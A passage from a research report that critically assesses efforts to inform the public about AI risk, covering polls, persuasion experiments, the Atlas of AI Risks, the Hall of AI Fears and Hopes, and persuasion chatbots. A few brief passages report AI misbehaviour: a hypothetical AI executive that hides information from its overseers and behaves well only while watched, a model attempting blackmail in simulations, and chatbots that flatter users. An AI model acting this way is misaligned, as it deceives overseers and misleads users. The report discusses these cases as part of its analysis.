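The 70%, 40% and 93% figures come from three different populations, so they don't establish a fall followed by a rise. The voters were meant to represent the country, the undergraduates were at one university, and the lecture audience had come to hear about extinction. The two American polls from summer 2023 differ by 11 points, although they were only about seven weeks apart. Differences in who took part and which answers they could choose are a more likely cause than a national change of mind. Only the last two rows compare the same people. The clearer change there was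 in strength of feeling, as the share who agreed strongly rose from 73% to 85%.

Agreement with the sentence is also a poor measure of belief in the danger, because the sentence is about priorities. *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* examined people's reasons for rejecting it and found that only 23.4% said AI would not cause extinction. Many others argued that different threats were more imminent, which a person could believe while still thinking the risk from AI is real.

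The Existential Risk Observatory, a group that works to raise awareness of extinction risks, has come close to measuring a trend by asking similar people the same question repeatedly. Since December 2022 it has asked Americans recruited through Prolific to name three events that could cause human extinction within 100 years. The share who mentioned AI or robots was 7% at first, then 12% in April 2023, 15% in April 2024, 24% in December 2025 and 34% in a further survey in 2026. With about 300 people in each survey, the true size of the last ten-point rise could be anywhere from 3 to 17 points. The Observatory calls the method rough and puts little weight on the exact figure of 34%. Still, because the question does not mention AI, the series shows fairly clearly that the danger now comes to mind for more people. It cannot show whether MIRI's book contributed, since AI also improved a great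 deal and received heavy news coverage over the same period.

### Earlier tests with articles and videos

The Observatory had also tested persuasion before the book existed. *Paper Summary* (Otto, 2023) describes an experiment in which Alexia Georgiadis showed 500 American and Dutch people one of ten news articles or videos about existential risk from AI, with 50 people per item. Their average estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction within a century rose from 13.5% to 20.3%. Videos raised it by 4.8 points more than articles did.

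That rise of 6.8 points is close to the 6.4 at Harvard, although the Harvard audience's initial estimate was nearly four times as high. The similarity may be a coincidence, as the questions covered different periods and outcomes. Still, the rise makes it less likely that only people who seek out such lectures can be persuaded. This study shares the main weaknesses of the Harvard one, because it had no control group and people gave their second estimate straight after the article or video. Prolific's members are also more liberal and better educated than the public, as one commenter on Otto's summary pointed out.

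In April 2023 the Existential Risk Observatory tested seven more items on 350 Americans. A blunt article in *Time* by Yudkowsky, which called for shutting AI development down, raised the average estimate by 11 points, more than any other item. A second *Time* article, by Barten and Yampolskiy, raised it by about 4. Both articles raised concern by 1.3 points on a scale from 0 to 10. The blunt article may therefore have changed what people thought likely without worrying them more than the other did. With only 50 readers for each article, the gap in estimates could also be due to chance. If individual changes had a standard deviation of 20 points, the gap of 7 points would have a standard error of 4.

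In *Effective AI Outreach*, Wilson reports a pilot study of 100 Americans, 79% of whom said they were more concerned about catastrophic risks from AI after about three minutes, most of it spent reading. But Wilson asked people to judge how their own views had changed, and gave them three "more concerned" options and only one "less concerned" option. The sample also included 20 friends and relatives.

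One reader of the Existential Risk Observatory's results objected to the exercise because they didn't want to measure success by how many people had a new nightmare. Someone replied, in the comments on the Observatory's *Paper Summary*, that people can cope with such feelings and have a right to know. That is a good reason to tell people about the danger, but not to treat a higher estimate of the risk as a better one.

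### How long persuasion lasts

None of these studies included a later follow-up, and no study of extinction messages appears to have tracked participants for months. Research on other topics suggests that most of a single message's effect fades, though how quickly varies a good deal.

*The Persistence of Survey Experimental Treatment Effects* cites an early experiment in which people who read a news story in favour of regulating hog farms supported regulation 24 points more than people who read one against it. Three weeks later the gap was 25 points. Such a lasting effect seems to be unusual. *Dynamic Persuasion* (Baum, Berinsky and colleagues, 2025) found that the effect of a short article or video clip could last up to a week. In *Repeated Messaging Increases the Durability of Political Persuasion*, a study of climate messages with 2,588 participants, a single message kept 32% of its effect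 after one week. Three messages kept 83%, but they did not persuade people more strongly than one message, and their advantage was gone after eight weeks. By then only 6% to 8% of people remained persuaded.

The study with the longest follow-up tested conversations, which makes it the closest to the Harvard event. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), people in Britain discussed policy issues by text with a human persuader or an AI system, typically for about 14 minutes. Human persuaders, including champion debaters, shifted opinions by 7.3 points on a 100-point scale. Five to ten months later, 0.4 points remained, which the researchers could not distinguish from zero. The AI systems' effect fell from 12.9 points to 1.9.

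If the Harvard effect faded as fast as the effect of a single climate message, the 6.4-point rise would shrink to about 2 points after a week. If it faded as the human persuaders' effect did in Britain, about 0.3 points would be left by the following winter. It might last longer, because some of the audience presumably read the book afterwards and because AI stays in the news. MIRI's communications strategy relies on this kind of repetition. In its example, someone first hears of the danger on a talk show, then looks up a book or website, and then follows MIRI on social media, where they see regular reminders. Judging by the climate study, the reminders would have to continue for as long as MIRI wants the effect to last.

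Fading also matters less for some audiences. A legislator who hears the argument in the week of a vote needs to stay persuaded for only a few days, while a voter who hears it in March has to remember it in November.

A follow-up survey could also help address the demand effect, in which people tell researchers what they want to hear. Hackenburg and colleagues argue that this cannot easily explain effects that persist for months. When a talk like Soares's has more applicants than seats, the organisers could assign places by lottery and survey both the winners and the losers three months later. Any difference between the two groups would be due to the talk, and the speaker would not be there to influence their answers.

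## The Atlas of AI Risks: a visual tool for the general public

Soares wanted his Harvard audience to accept a conclusion. The Atlas of AI Risks, an interactive website from Nokia Bell Labs, the telecoms company's research arm, is meant to set out the facts and let people judge for themselves. In a test, people liked it better than a standard dashboard, but the researchers did not report whether its users knew more or judged better afterwards.

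### A database built for experts

The AI Incident Database collects reports of harm involving AI, such as YouTube's recommendations showing disturbing videos to children. Bogucka, Šćepanović and Quercia (2024) argue in *Atlas of AI Risks* that such tools serve experts and concentrate on technical faults, so ordinary people can't easily see how AI might affect their lives. They cite Ojewale and colleagues' survey of 390 AI auditing tools, which found only two ways of communicating with ordinary people.

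That count is less damning than it sounds, because auditing tools are mostly for auditors and the count leaves out news reports, videos and school lessons. The database records only harm, which limits its value for informing the public more than its technical language does, since anyone can understand the YouTube incident. Readers cannot compare the harm with the benefits or see how often a system works without trouble. But the database does offer evidence that something really happened, which an imagined scenario does not.

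### From 22 uses to 138

The team chose facial recognition as its test case and recruited 40 Americans with an interest in technology, who wrote emails asking regulators to ban particular uses of it or to adopt them more widely. The participants named 22 uses, 18 risks, eight benefits and nine mitigations (ways to reduce a risk). Their emails contained 82 mentions of risks but only 19 of benefits. They mentioned discrimination most often (10 times), and misidentification six times. Li and colleagues' participants, who were thinking about chatbots, had worried mainly about wrong answers, so the faults people notice seem to depend a good deal on the technology.

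Participants also compared three possible designs, and 22 of the 40 preferred a guided story. Some feared that a story could slant the picture towards risks or benefits. The team drew six requirements from their comments:

| Requirement | How the Atlas meets it |
|---|---|
| Show many uses | One dot for each of 138 uses |
| Assess each use evenly | Lists of benefits, risks and mitigations |
| Organise the uses | A map with similar uses close together, plus colours and filters |
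| Reduce complexity | A story in five parts, with details on request |
| Appeal to non-technical people | Everyday examples, such as unlocking a phone |
| Make exploring engaging | A search box, animations and a counter of uses explored |

Twenty-two uses were too few for this, so the team had GPT-4, a leading language model at the time, write the content:

1. GPT-4 proposed three uses of facial recognition in each of 46 areas of life, such as finance, which gave 138.
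2. It assigned each use a risk level under the EU AI Act, the European Union's law on AI. It then looked for ways the use might violate human rights or hinder the United Nations' development goals.
3. It looked for benefits to the same rights and goals.
4. It proposed mitigations for the risks.

An image generator then drew a picture for each use. The method for the first step comes from *ExploreGen* (Herdel, Šćepanović and colleagues, 2024), which developed it to help AI practitioners brainstorm. Developers can discard a far-fetched suggestion, but errors matter more on a finished website, where members of the public have less reason to doubt what they read.

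### Checkers who seldom agreed on the errors

Two of the authors and six of their colleagues at Nokia checked the lists, with three people reviewing each use. They judged 93% of the risks, 95% of the mitigations and 82% of the benefits to be correct, meaning realistic and likely. Nearly one in five benefits failed, which is a lot for a tool meant to give a balanced view. The team says it removed incoherent material by hand.

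The checkers' agreement with one another was low, with intraclass correlations of 25% for risks, 23% for mitigations and 47% for benefits. This measure is near zero when checkers agree no more than they would by chance and 100% when they agree completely. It can be low even when they agree about most items. Suppose two checkers each reject 7 of 100 risks but have only two rejections in common. They agree on 90 risks, accepting 88 and rejecting two. If each had rejected 7 at random, they would have agreed on about 87. Their agreement is therefore only 3 points above chance, out of a possible 13, or about 23%.

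The low figures suggest that when one checker rejected an item, the others often accepted it. That makes it hard to say which items are bad, but it doesn't mean that most of the Atlas is wrong. All eight checkers worked for the same company and had experience in responsible AI. A panel that included a police officer and someone arrested after a false match would probably have disagreed more.

GPT-4's errors in assigning risk levels tended toward low risk. For 14 uses, it chose low risk where experts thought there was too little information to decide. Today's models would probably write better lists, but that would not resolve disagreements among the people who check them.

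### One use, as a reader meets it

The Atlas starts with its guided story, which explains how facial recognition works and introduces the 138 dots. The story then highlights everyday uses, groups the dots by risk level, and shows that even low-risk uses can cause harm. After that, the reader can explore freely. Pointing at a dot brings up a picture, a short description and a risk level. Clicking on it opens a profile of benefits, risks and mitigations, with boxes showing whom they affect.

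A supermarket checkout that recognises customers by their faces, irises and fingerprints shows what such a profile can contain. Bogucka, Constantinides and colleagues (2025), in *Impact Assessment Card*, used this invented system as the main example for a one-page card with much the same parts as an Atlas profile. The card classes the checkout as high risk because it identifies people from their bodies. It lists less fraud, shorter waits, less need for cash and cards, better stock control and less need for checkout staff as benefits. The risks and mitigations are as follows:

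| Risk | Mitigation |
|---|---|
| Leaks of customer data | Regular security updates |
| Unauthorised tracking of customers' behaviour | Explicit consent before the store uses purchase records |
| Delays when the power or network fails | Ordinary ways to pay remain available |
| Customers who don't know how to use it | Help for those customers |
| Exclusion of people who struggle with digital technology | Voice control and adaptable screens |

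A shopper could read this in a minute and learn something useful, for example that the store might want to reuse purchase records. But the card's content depends heavily on who writes the lists. It counts needing fewer staff as a benefit, and it names customers, the store, and "institutions and environment" as affected groups, but not cashiers. Many readers would list the staff cuts as a risk instead, since messages about jobs came first in Trippenbach and colleagues' test. The Atlas team had itself criticized earlier tools for overlooking job loss.

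Misidentification is also missing. According to *Impact Assessment Card*, the system identifies 92% of faces correctly, so if 1,000 customers a day relied on their faces alone, it would misidentify about 80 of them. The card reports the accuracy figure in a technical section, and readers have to do this calculation themselves to discover the risk.

### What a dot stands for

Bogucka, Šćepanović and Quercia write that showing each use as a dot helps people understand "the overall probability of risks of facial recognition", but this is doubtful. Of the 138 dots, 76 (55%) are high risk or unacceptable, and that share depends on which uses GPT-4 proposed when asked for three in every area of life. Unlocking a phone, which people do billions of times a day, gets one dot, the same as tracking poachers. "High risk" is also a legal category that depends largely on what a system is for and does not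 measure a particular person's chance of being harmed.

The team later extended the Atlas beyond facial recognition, using 649 records from the AI Incident Database. The researchers used GPT-4 to infer what use of AI could have led to each incident, then merged similar uses, leaving 379. They combined 53 incidents involving self-driving taxis and delivery vehicles into a single dot. The dots in this version are linked to real events, but 53 incidents can take up the same space as one, so the map is a poor guide to how common each kind of harm is.

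It is also less clear that the extended Atlas aims only to inform. Information is Beautiful Awards' *Atlas of AI Risks by Nokia Bell Labs*, a showcase entry for a data visualisation prize, says it gives the public the power to "push back against AI's growing influence". Someone who studied the Atlas and decided that facial recognition at airports was a good idea would count as a success if the aim were to inform, but not if it were to encourage resistance.

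### The test on 140 Americans

The team tested the facial recognition version on 140 Americans with roughly the national mix of ages, sexes and ethnic groups. Everyone first wrote a short email asking policymakers to stop some uses of facial recognition and approve others. A random half then used the Atlas, while the other half used a dashboard modelled on the AI Incident Database's map of incidents. Both groups wrote a second email and rated their tool. Bogucka and colleagues report these results:

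| Measure | Atlas | Dashboard |
|---|---|---|
| Said it helped them understand both risks and benefits | 53% | 32% |
| Usability score, from 0 to 100 | 68 | 50 |
| Average time spent | 10 min 17 s | 6 min 28 s |

With 70 people in each group, the true gap on the first measure could be from about 5 to 37 percentage points. The Atlas probably did better, but nearly half of its users did not say it helped them see both sides. A usability score of 68 is about average on this scale, so the Atlas's lead is partly because people found the dashboard awkward to use. People with little technical knowledge found the Atlas about as usable as others did, which is encouraging for a public tool.

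The comparison was also somewhat uneven. The dashboard offered news articles about risks and benefits, while the Atlas listed both. The 53% may therefore mainly reflect people noticing the lists. The Atlas also added a story, pictures and a different layout, so the test cannot show which of these mattered.

A more serious problem is that none of the three measures tests knowledge. People can enjoy a website and still leave it with a false belief. Extra minutes may reflect interest, or only the time it takes to get through a five-part story. The two sets of emails could have shown whether people argued better after using the Atlas, but the paper reports no scores for them.

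### People who had already made up their minds

Participants' comments suggested another limit. The team concluded from 20 comments that the Atlas "did not support participants who had strong pre-existing opinions about facial recognition". In another 19, participants said they wanted more detail about each use.

One explanation is that these people did not need help. They had already written one email, and someone who firmly opposes police use of facial recognition could write the second without consulting a map. If so, we can infer little from the finding about whether they learned anything.

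Their disagreement may also have been about values. Suppose two people both accept that cameras in a railway station would catch some fugitives and would record every passenger. One thinks the arrests justify the recording and the other doesn't. A list of both points gives neither of them a reason to change their mind, as Fischhoff's objection to the deficit model would predict. Kahan's work suggests that people may instead believe the half of a balanced list that suits their values and dismiss the rest.

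The Atlas also shows everyone the same profiles, whatever their reasons for supporting or opposing a use, while the tools in the next section adapt to the user's views. The evidence does not favour any one of these explanations, since it consists of comments and the team did not measure how strong people's opinions were. If informed people keep their opinions, that is a failure only if they ignored a fact that, by their own standards, should have changed their minds.

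### How to tell whether a tool informs

The National Research Council's standard for informing people requires both understanding and satisfaction. The 53% figure comes closer to measuring satisfaction.

Testing understanding would require questions with right answers. After people used the Atlas, researchers could ask them which uses European law bans, or have them estimate how many of 1,000 shoppers a checkout with 92% accuracy would misidentify. Researchers could also ask what might go wrong with a use that is not in the Atlas, such as a school that takes attendance by scanning faces. Good answers to that question would show that people had learned something general about how facial recognition fails. Repeating the questions a month later would show whether they remembered what they had learned.

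Researchers should also ask how sure people are of each answer, because a tool can increase confidence faster than knowledge, and a satisfaction survey would probably count that as a success. Suppose people answer 60% of the questions correctly before using the tool and are 60% sure on average. Afterwards they answer 70% correctly but are 90% sure. They have learned something, but they are now worse calibrated, with confidence 20 percentage points above their accuracy.

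Finally, researchers could check whether people's choices match their priorities. Someone who ranks privacy above convenience but approves the supermarket checkout may have missed the line about tracking. Each of these measures needs a comparison group that reads something simple, such as a short news article, because even a poor tool may do better than a confusing dashboard.

### The Impact Assessment Card

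The later test of the one-page card came closer to measuring understanding, because the researchers scored what people wrote. They had designed the card with three focus groups of four people each, drawn from AI developers, compliance experts (who check that systems follow the law) and ordinary people. Modeled partly on food nutrition labels, the card puts each risk next to its mitigation and includes the system's accuracy, its legal risk level, a contact for complaints and a code that links to a full report. Most phrases have 11 words or fewer, and the text suits readers aged 16 or 17.

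The test involved 235 Americans: 65 developers, 65 compliance experts and 105 ordinary people who matched the population by age, sex and race. Each person saw two invented systems, the supermarket checkout and a licence plate reader for a car park. One was described on a card and the other in a full impact assessment report. Participants wrote an email about each system, recommending or opposing it. Two of the paper's authors scored the emails from 1 to 5 without knowing which document the writer had used.

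| Group | Email quality (card, report) | Time (card, report) | Usability (card, report) | Preferred the card |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers | 3.53, 2.17 | 6:05, 7:40 | 67, 59 | 58% |
| Compliance experts | 3.59, 2.31 | 7:24, 9:55 | 69, 58 | 58% |
| Ordinary people | 2.92, 1.91 | 5:26, 6:34 | 63, 49 | 70% |

These are large differences. Ordinary people who used the card wrote better emails than developers and experts who used the report. They also gave more arguments with the card, 2.3 on average against 1.6. Bogucka and colleagues count the shorter time as a success, although the Atlas paper had counted a longer time as one. Both can be reasonable, since the Atlas is for exploring and the card is for a quick decision, but the contrast confirms that time alone is a poor measure of understanding.

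The scoring favoured the card in one respect. An email needed at least two risks and two mitigations for a score of 3, and the card lists risks and mitigations side by side in short phrases, so a writer could earn much of the score by copying them. The scorers' guide also did not include a check on whether the writer's claims were true. In one email that received a 3, the writer supported the checkout because a thief who tried to pay with a stolen bank card "will be caught". But according to the card, the store would still accept ordinary payments, so the thief could avoid the scanner.

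The full report was also a weak comparison, because its main readers are regulators and independent experts. The test shows that a short summary is better than a long document for writing a quick email, but it doesn't show how much people learn from the card compared with a newspaper article. The paper also doesn't compare how many people supported each system after reading the card and after reading the report, which would show whether the card makes systems look safer. There is some reason to check this, because people who advised against a system had about 40% lower odds of preferring the card than people who recommended it. Perhaps opponents wanted more evidence than one page could hold. One developer found the card so simple that "there may be something missing in the big picture", and the researchers do not think it can replace full reports.

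### A danger that does not fit the format

The Atlas describes every use of AI by its purpose, its capability, who uses it, whom it affects and the field it belongs to. This works for a checkout or a licence plate reader but works badly for existential risk, because a superintelligence that had escaped human control would no longer serve its user's purpose. A card could describe a company that lets AI run a power grid, and list loss of control among the risks. But the final version of the card also rates each risk's severity from very low to very high, and someone would have to choose the rating. Eight colleagues at one company agreed only weakly about the risks of facial recognition, which has been in use for years. Experts on extinction risk would disagree far more, and a single rating would hide their disagreement from the reader.

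## Tools that start from what the user already believes

The Atlas showed every visitor the same profiles and gave little help to people with firm opinions. Other tools ask for a person's views first and use the answers to decide what to show. This should make the information more relevant, since someone who doubts that AI will ever be powerful needs a different explanation from someone who trusts companies to test it. But knowing people's views also helps a tool's makers steer or flatter them, and almost nobody has measured how often either happens.

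### A portrait among the famous

The Hall of AI Fears and Hopes is a website from the laboratory that made the Atlas. Moreira, Constantinides and colleagues (2025), in *The Hall of AI Fears and Hopes*, used it to compare the public's views with those of 100 prominent people in AI. A visitor goes through six steps:

1. They describe AI as they would to a friend.
2. They fill in one card for fears and one for hopes. On each, they rate the strength of the feeling from 0 to 10, write down what they fear or hope for, and guess how widely others agree.
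3. They browse portraits of the 100 figures, with the more fearful on a black background and the more hopeful on a white one. Clicking on a portrait brings up that person's views.
4. They give their age, gender, ethnicity, education and job, and answer questions about their knowledge of AI.
5. They imagine looking back from ten years ahead and choose between ten random pairs of goals on which society could have spent money. The site uses everyone's choices to rank 40 goals drawn from the figures' own fears and hopes.
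6. They see their own portrait in the gallery, placed by how fearful or hopeful they are and by how closely they resemble the three figures most like them.

The last step uses cosine similarity, which treats each person as a list of numbers and compares the directions of the lists. Suppose the numbers stood for concern about jobs, privacy and loss of control. A visitor with (2, 0, 1) and a figure with (4, 0, 2) would have a similarity of 1, because their concerns are in the same proportions, even though the figure is twice as worried. Someone who cared only about privacy, with (0, 3, 0), would have a similarity of 0 to both.

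The real match also takes age, gender and ethnicity into account, because people tend to pay more attention to those who resemble them. A young woman may therefore be matched with a young female founder partly because of their shared age and gender. That probably makes the result more engaging, but the result is less informative about whose opinions she shares.

The figures come from *Time* magazine's 2023 list of the most influential people in AI. Moreira and colleagues read the magazine's interviews and marked passages as fears or hopes. A visitor in 2026 therefore sees what these people said three years earlier, when AI was much less capable, and some may have changed their minds since.

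### What 330 Americans feared and hoped for

Moreira and colleagues recruited 330 Americans to match the population by age, sex, ethnicity and politics. Participants averaged 0.8 on a scale from −10 (entirely fearful) to 10 (entirely hopeful). The researchers conclude that the public fears AI getting out of control, while the prominent figures stress regulation and see more benefits.

People's cards only partly support this. Job losses came up 144 times, irresponsible use 66 times, misinformation 55 times and uncontrollable AI 49 times. Adding the 19 mentions of AI becoming conscious would bring uncontrollable AI to 68, less than half the figure for jobs. Job losses were also the most common theme among the prominent figures, with 13 mentions, followed by loss of privacy with 12 and irresponsible use with 11.

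The ranking of goals gives more support to the team's conclusion. Keeping AI under human oversight came third of 40 and preventing it from destroying humanity came sixth, while none of the top ten goals mentioned job losses. But people wrote their cards before they saw the gallery and ranked the goals afterwards. By then, everyone in the analysis had read the views of at least five figures. Some may have ranked extinction highly because they had just read about it. Others may always have thought it important but needed a reminder, much as participants in Li and colleagues' study rated as likely some dangers that had not occurred to them.

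The public's fear of losing control is compatible with the famous figures' interest in regulation, because regulation is one way of keeping control. The public ranked "Set clear objectives and strict guardrails for AI" fourth, and ranked stopping strict regulation from slowing AI down last. On this evidence, ordinary Americans wanted rules at least as much as the figures did.

The figures did describe benefits in more detail than the public. Moreira and colleagues found 71 distinct hopes among 100 figures and 75 among 330 members of the public, whose answers were often as vague as "doing positive things for mankind". But the figures had long interviews about their own work, while members of the public had at most 350 characters per answer. Interviewing the public at length, for example by asking a nurse what AI could do in her hospital, would probably close some of the gap.

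### Which figures were closest to the public

To compare a group of figures with the public, the team calculated a misalignment score, which is the average position of the group's goals in the public's ranking, weighted by how often the group mentioned each goal. A score of 0 means complete agreement, and random choices would produce 0.5. For example, the public ranked human oversight 3rd and young people on AI advisory boards 36th, about 5% and 90% of the way down the list. A group that mentioned the first goal three times and the second once would score (3 × 0.05 + 1 × 0.90)/4, or about 0.26. The team then adjusted the scores because some groups had mentioned more goals than others.

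Figures under 38 were closest to the public, followed by academics and people who were not billionaires. White figures and those working outside Silicon Valley were also comparatively close. Older figures were furthest from the public, and billionaires were also far from it. The billionaires talked more about productivity and leisure, but there were only 11 of them, so a few interviews could have determined their score.

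The team also compared groups of figures with the same groups in the public. Young figures matched young participants well, but prominent women and people of colour matched women and people of colour in the public poorly. Moreira and colleagues suggest that people from these groups who reach powerful positions tend to conform to the culture they find there. But they may instead have raised goals such as removing bias from hiring software and including under-represented communities more often than other figures did, and these goals came in the bottom quarter of the public's ranking.

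Chance may also have contributed. With 330 people judging ten pairs each, a goal appeared at most about 165 times, so the share of comparisons it won could be off by 8 percentage points, or about 11 points among women alone. This uncertainty makes a group's ranking more random and pulls its scores towards 0.5. Chance cannot be the whole explanation, because the comparison between young figures and young participants was subject to the same uncertainty.

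The site uses gender and ethnicity to decide which figures a visitor resembles, even though the team found that both are poor guides to shared opinions.

### A guess about motives

The paper's abstract adds that the people on the list emphasise regulation "seemingly to deflect attention" from an alleged focus on making money. The team counted themes in magazine interviews and did not measure motives. An executive who wanted to distract the public could give the same interview as one who was sincerely worried. Only 31% of the people on the list worked in industry, and the rest included academics, artists and government advisers, many of whom had little to gain from distracting the public. Lazar and colleagues voiced a similar suspicion about industry leaders in 2023, so it is worth investigating, but these data cannot confirm it.

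A hundred famous people are also not representative of everyone who works on AI. In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) were concerned that a few powerful voices dominate the public debate, and surveyed more than 4,000 AI researchers to see whether those voices were representative. A new version of the Hall could match visitors with respondents to a similar survey. The respondents would be less engaging than celebrities, but their answers would be more recent and would give visitors a better idea of how common their own views are among experts.

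### What users said it did to their beliefs

Moreira and colleagues found 40 comments about whether the site had reinforced people's beliefs, and classed 27 as positive, 8 as neutral and 5 as negative. In the positive comments, participants most often said the site had broadened their perspective (6) or helped them form or refine an opinion (5). One participant had not previously considered how AI might hurt Black and Hispanic people. In the neutral comments, participants reported no significant change of belief (3) or said the site had only confirmed what they already thought (2). In the negative comments, participants mostly questioned whether the figures' opinions were relevant.

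These comments suggest that few people felt the site had merely confirmed their views, but they cover at most 12% of the participants, and people are bad at noticing when a website has flattered them. Everyone rated their fear and hope before seeing the gallery. The team could easily have asked for the same ratings at the end, which would have been a better measure, but the paper reports no second rating. If people matched with fearful figures had become more fearful and people matched with hopeful figures more hopeful, the site would have been reinforcing their opinions.

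Participants rated the site 5.2 out of 7 for usefulness in thinking about AI, and 62% preferred it to an ordinary survey. But the Hall can't reply to visitors. Someone who fears AI because of a misunderstanding gets a portrait next to famous people with similar fears, and nobody corrects the misunderstanding.

### An argument with branches

*AI safety arguments* (Trötzmüller and Gates, 2023) is an online guide that does give users replies. Trötzmüller and Gates wanted it to reproduce the experience of Vael Gates's interviews with 97 AI researchers. They also drew on Lukas Trötzmüller's interviews with 22 effective altruists, members of a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good. Trötzmüller had picked people who doubted the arguments for existential risk from AI or the importance of working on it. One of them, quoted in *Why EAs are skeptical about AI Safety*, was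 a translator, in a field where people had heard for decades that machines were about to replace them.

The guide's five chapters cover when generally capable AI will arrive, why AI systems do not always do what people want, what incentives they might have to avoid being switched off, how they might be dangerous, and what safety work people could do. Readers who agree with a chapter's opening argument can go straight to the next chapter, while those who disagree choose from a list of objections.

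Suppose a reader in the second chapter does not accept that highly intelligent systems will fail to do exactly what their designers intended. In the interviews, Gates illustrated this argument with an AI chief executive told to maximise profit without exploiting anyone or causing side effects, instructions that are hard to express mathematically. The reader objects that companies will test such a system before they use it. According to *Interviews*, the project's summary of its results, this was one of the researchers' most common objections. It leads to a separate article with possible counterarguments. An obvious one is that a capable system might behave well only while people are checking it. In another of Gates's examples, the AI chief executive needs human approval for its plans and gets it by leaving information out of a memo. The reader then marks whether the counterargument is plausible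 and returns to the start of the chapter, where they can try another objection or move on.

This saves people from reading replies to objections they don't hold, and real researchers supplied most of the objections. But readers who disagree get a text arguing against them, while the announcement describes nothing similar for readers who agree. The last page shows how a reader's answers compare with the average visitor's. Trötzmüller and Gates first released the guide to effective altruists and people working on AI safety, so its early average visitor was probably much more convinced than most people. A newcomer could take that average as a sign of what sensible people think.

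Making users choose between agreeing and disagreeing also hides mixed views. At least 18 of the 97 researchers called the argument in the second chapter valid at one point in their interview and invalid at another.

### Whether the guide worked

Nobody appears to have published a test of the guide. Trötzmüller and Gates asked readers for comments and were unsure that the guide was a good way to reach people. They worried that giving people a few options and then arguing at length against the one they picked might create resistance and do more harm than good.

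In a follow-up to the live interviews five to six months later, 51% of the researchers who replied said the conversation had had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 15% said it had led them to do something new in their work. Researchers who had accepted the argument in the second chapter were *less* likely to report a lasting effect (45%) than the others (60%), so the effect was not simply persuasion. These results may not carry over to a website that lists objections, because it offers only the arguments. In *Transcripts of interviews with AI researchers*, Gates attributed some of the interviews' success to being friendly, knowing the arguments and having a position at Stanford.

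An archived copy of the project's website still lists the guide, but some branches may no longer work. Its content is also dated. The interviews took place in early 2022, before ChatGPT, when 22% of the researchers thought AI would never reach the general abilities Gates asked about. The objection about testing has changed too, because a reader in 2026 can look at test results, such as the model that attempted blackmail in Anthropic's simulations.

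### Chatbots that answer objections

A chatbot lets people put an objection in their own words. AISafety.info, a site run by specialists and volunteers, offers one called Stampy alongside its human-written answers. According to the site's page *How does the Stampy chatbot work?*, the software searches a selected collection of articles and blog posts on AI safety for passages relevant to the question, has a language model summarize them, and displays the summary with links to the sources. The model can still make things up, so the site advises users to check the links.

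The only public evaluation of Stampy seems to be *Stampy chatbot usage recordings*, an informal, unsigned review of screen recordings of visits between June and early August 2024. Many visitors scrolled briefly and left. Some read the answer to a suggested question, but fewer asked another. A small number of outsiders asked sincere questions of their own, such as one in São Paulo who wondered why a superintelligent AI would not change its own objective to something easier. The reviewer thought the answers to these questions were satisfactory, but someone who asked whether AI would kill everyone got an error message. The recordings don't show what visitors learned.

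*We've automated x-risk-pilling people* (Samin, 2025) presents a newer chatbot, more openly meant to persuade, that explains why AI might kill everyone ("x-risk-pilling" is slang for converting people to that belief). Mikhail Samin had discussed the danger with people ranging from Uber drivers to MPs' staff, and found that their questions usually revealed which piece of information they lacked. The chatbot is meant to identify such gaps too. It asks for the user's age, profession and counterarguments, then tailors its reply to them. Samin considers about a third of its replies "basically perfect".

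After a reply, users can rate how helpful it was, from 0 ("Not at all") to 10 ("Completely changed my mind"). When Samin wrote the post, 24 ratings averaged 4.46, with a median of 5. The AI Safety and Governance Fund, the group behind the chatbot, gives the same average on its website, where it says that "People are convinced" and that users moved nearly halfway to a complete change of mind.

The ratings do not support that claim. The scale starts with helpfulness and ends with a change of mind, so someone could give a 5 because they found the reply moderately useful, without changing their mind at all. Users who became more sceptical have no clear way to say so. The average may also understate the effect on newcomers, since Samin reports that most of the zeros came from effective altruists and people who already agreed. With 24 ratings and a typical spread of 3 points, the average could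 be off by more than a point. The Fund also reports that about 5% of people who see its best advertisements click on them, which is evidence of curiosity.

In the comments on *We've automated x-risk-pilling people*, one reader proposed a better test. Researchers would recruit about 300 people through Prolific and ask them the Existential Risk Observatory's question about possible causes of human extinction, before and after they used the chatbot. Samin liked the idea, but no results appear to have come out. A control group that chatted about something else would make the test much more informative.

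### Relevance, steering and flattery

The case for such tools is strongest when people misunderstand AI in different ways. A chatbot can give every user an interview much like the one the mental models approach recommends. For ordinary conversation, the campaign group ControlAI similarly suggests in *Talking to friends and the public* starting with what the other person already cares about, and gives a sample script that compares AI to climate change. The script might work well on an environmentalist but badly on someone who thinks climate scientists exaggerate. A speaker who first asked about the listener's views would know whether to avoid the comparison.

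Knowing about users also makes them easier to steer. Samin collects ages and professions partly to learn which arguments work on which narrow groups, and is slightly more interested in what convinces people than in what they are curious about. When one commenter suggested a friendlier opening, such as "I care about your opinion, please share", Samin rejected it partly because it would be misleading. That answer is honest, and it confirms that the chatbot's questions are mainly meant to persuade.

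Another commenter told the chatbot that humanity was probably playing Russian roulette with five chambers loaded, and that this was still a very dumb idea and a reason to stop. The chatbot kept trying to convince the user that all six were loaded. The user already accepted the danger and the remedy, and disagreed only about how certain anyone can be. A tool meant to inform could have explained why experts disagree on that point.

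Chatbots can also fail in the opposite way, by flattering the user. A developer of AISafety.info's chatbot wrote in the same discussion that it is hard to make language models act curious about a user's views. When developers try, the models are liable to start agreeing with whatever the user thinks, and preventing that can make them stick rigidly to one position. Samin conceded that the persuasive chatbot also sometimes becomes too agreeable in long conversations.

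Researchers could tell these failures apart by recruiting people with different starting views. Suppose one group puts the chance of extinction at 1% and another at 60%. If a chatbot flatters its users, both groups should become more confident, and their estimates should stay the same or move further apart. If it steers them towards its makers' view, both estimates should rise. But good evidence of danger could also raise both estimates, so the researchers would need to include factual questions too, some with answers that make AI look less dangerous. They could also have the same language model try to persuade people that the risk is small. Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI systems out-argue expert human persuaders at first, so a chatbot might be able to persuade people in either direction. If it could, its success at raising concern would not be evidence that the concern was justified.

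In the meantime, links to sources offer some protection, because they let users catch invented claims. They help less when the selection of sources is one-sided. Stampy draws on a collection of AI safety writing, so a user can follow every link, find each summary accurate, and still not see the best case against the argument.

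## Insiders' warnings and election campaigns in autumn 2026

People who heard AI researchers warn of human extinction in September 2026 could not check all the evidence, because some of it lay in models that companies had not released. They had to decide how far to trust the speakers, who had inside knowledge of the technology but whose employers were preparing to sell shares to the public. Eight weeks later, Americans elected a new Congress after a campaign in which AI industry money funded messages on both sides.

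### Five days in September

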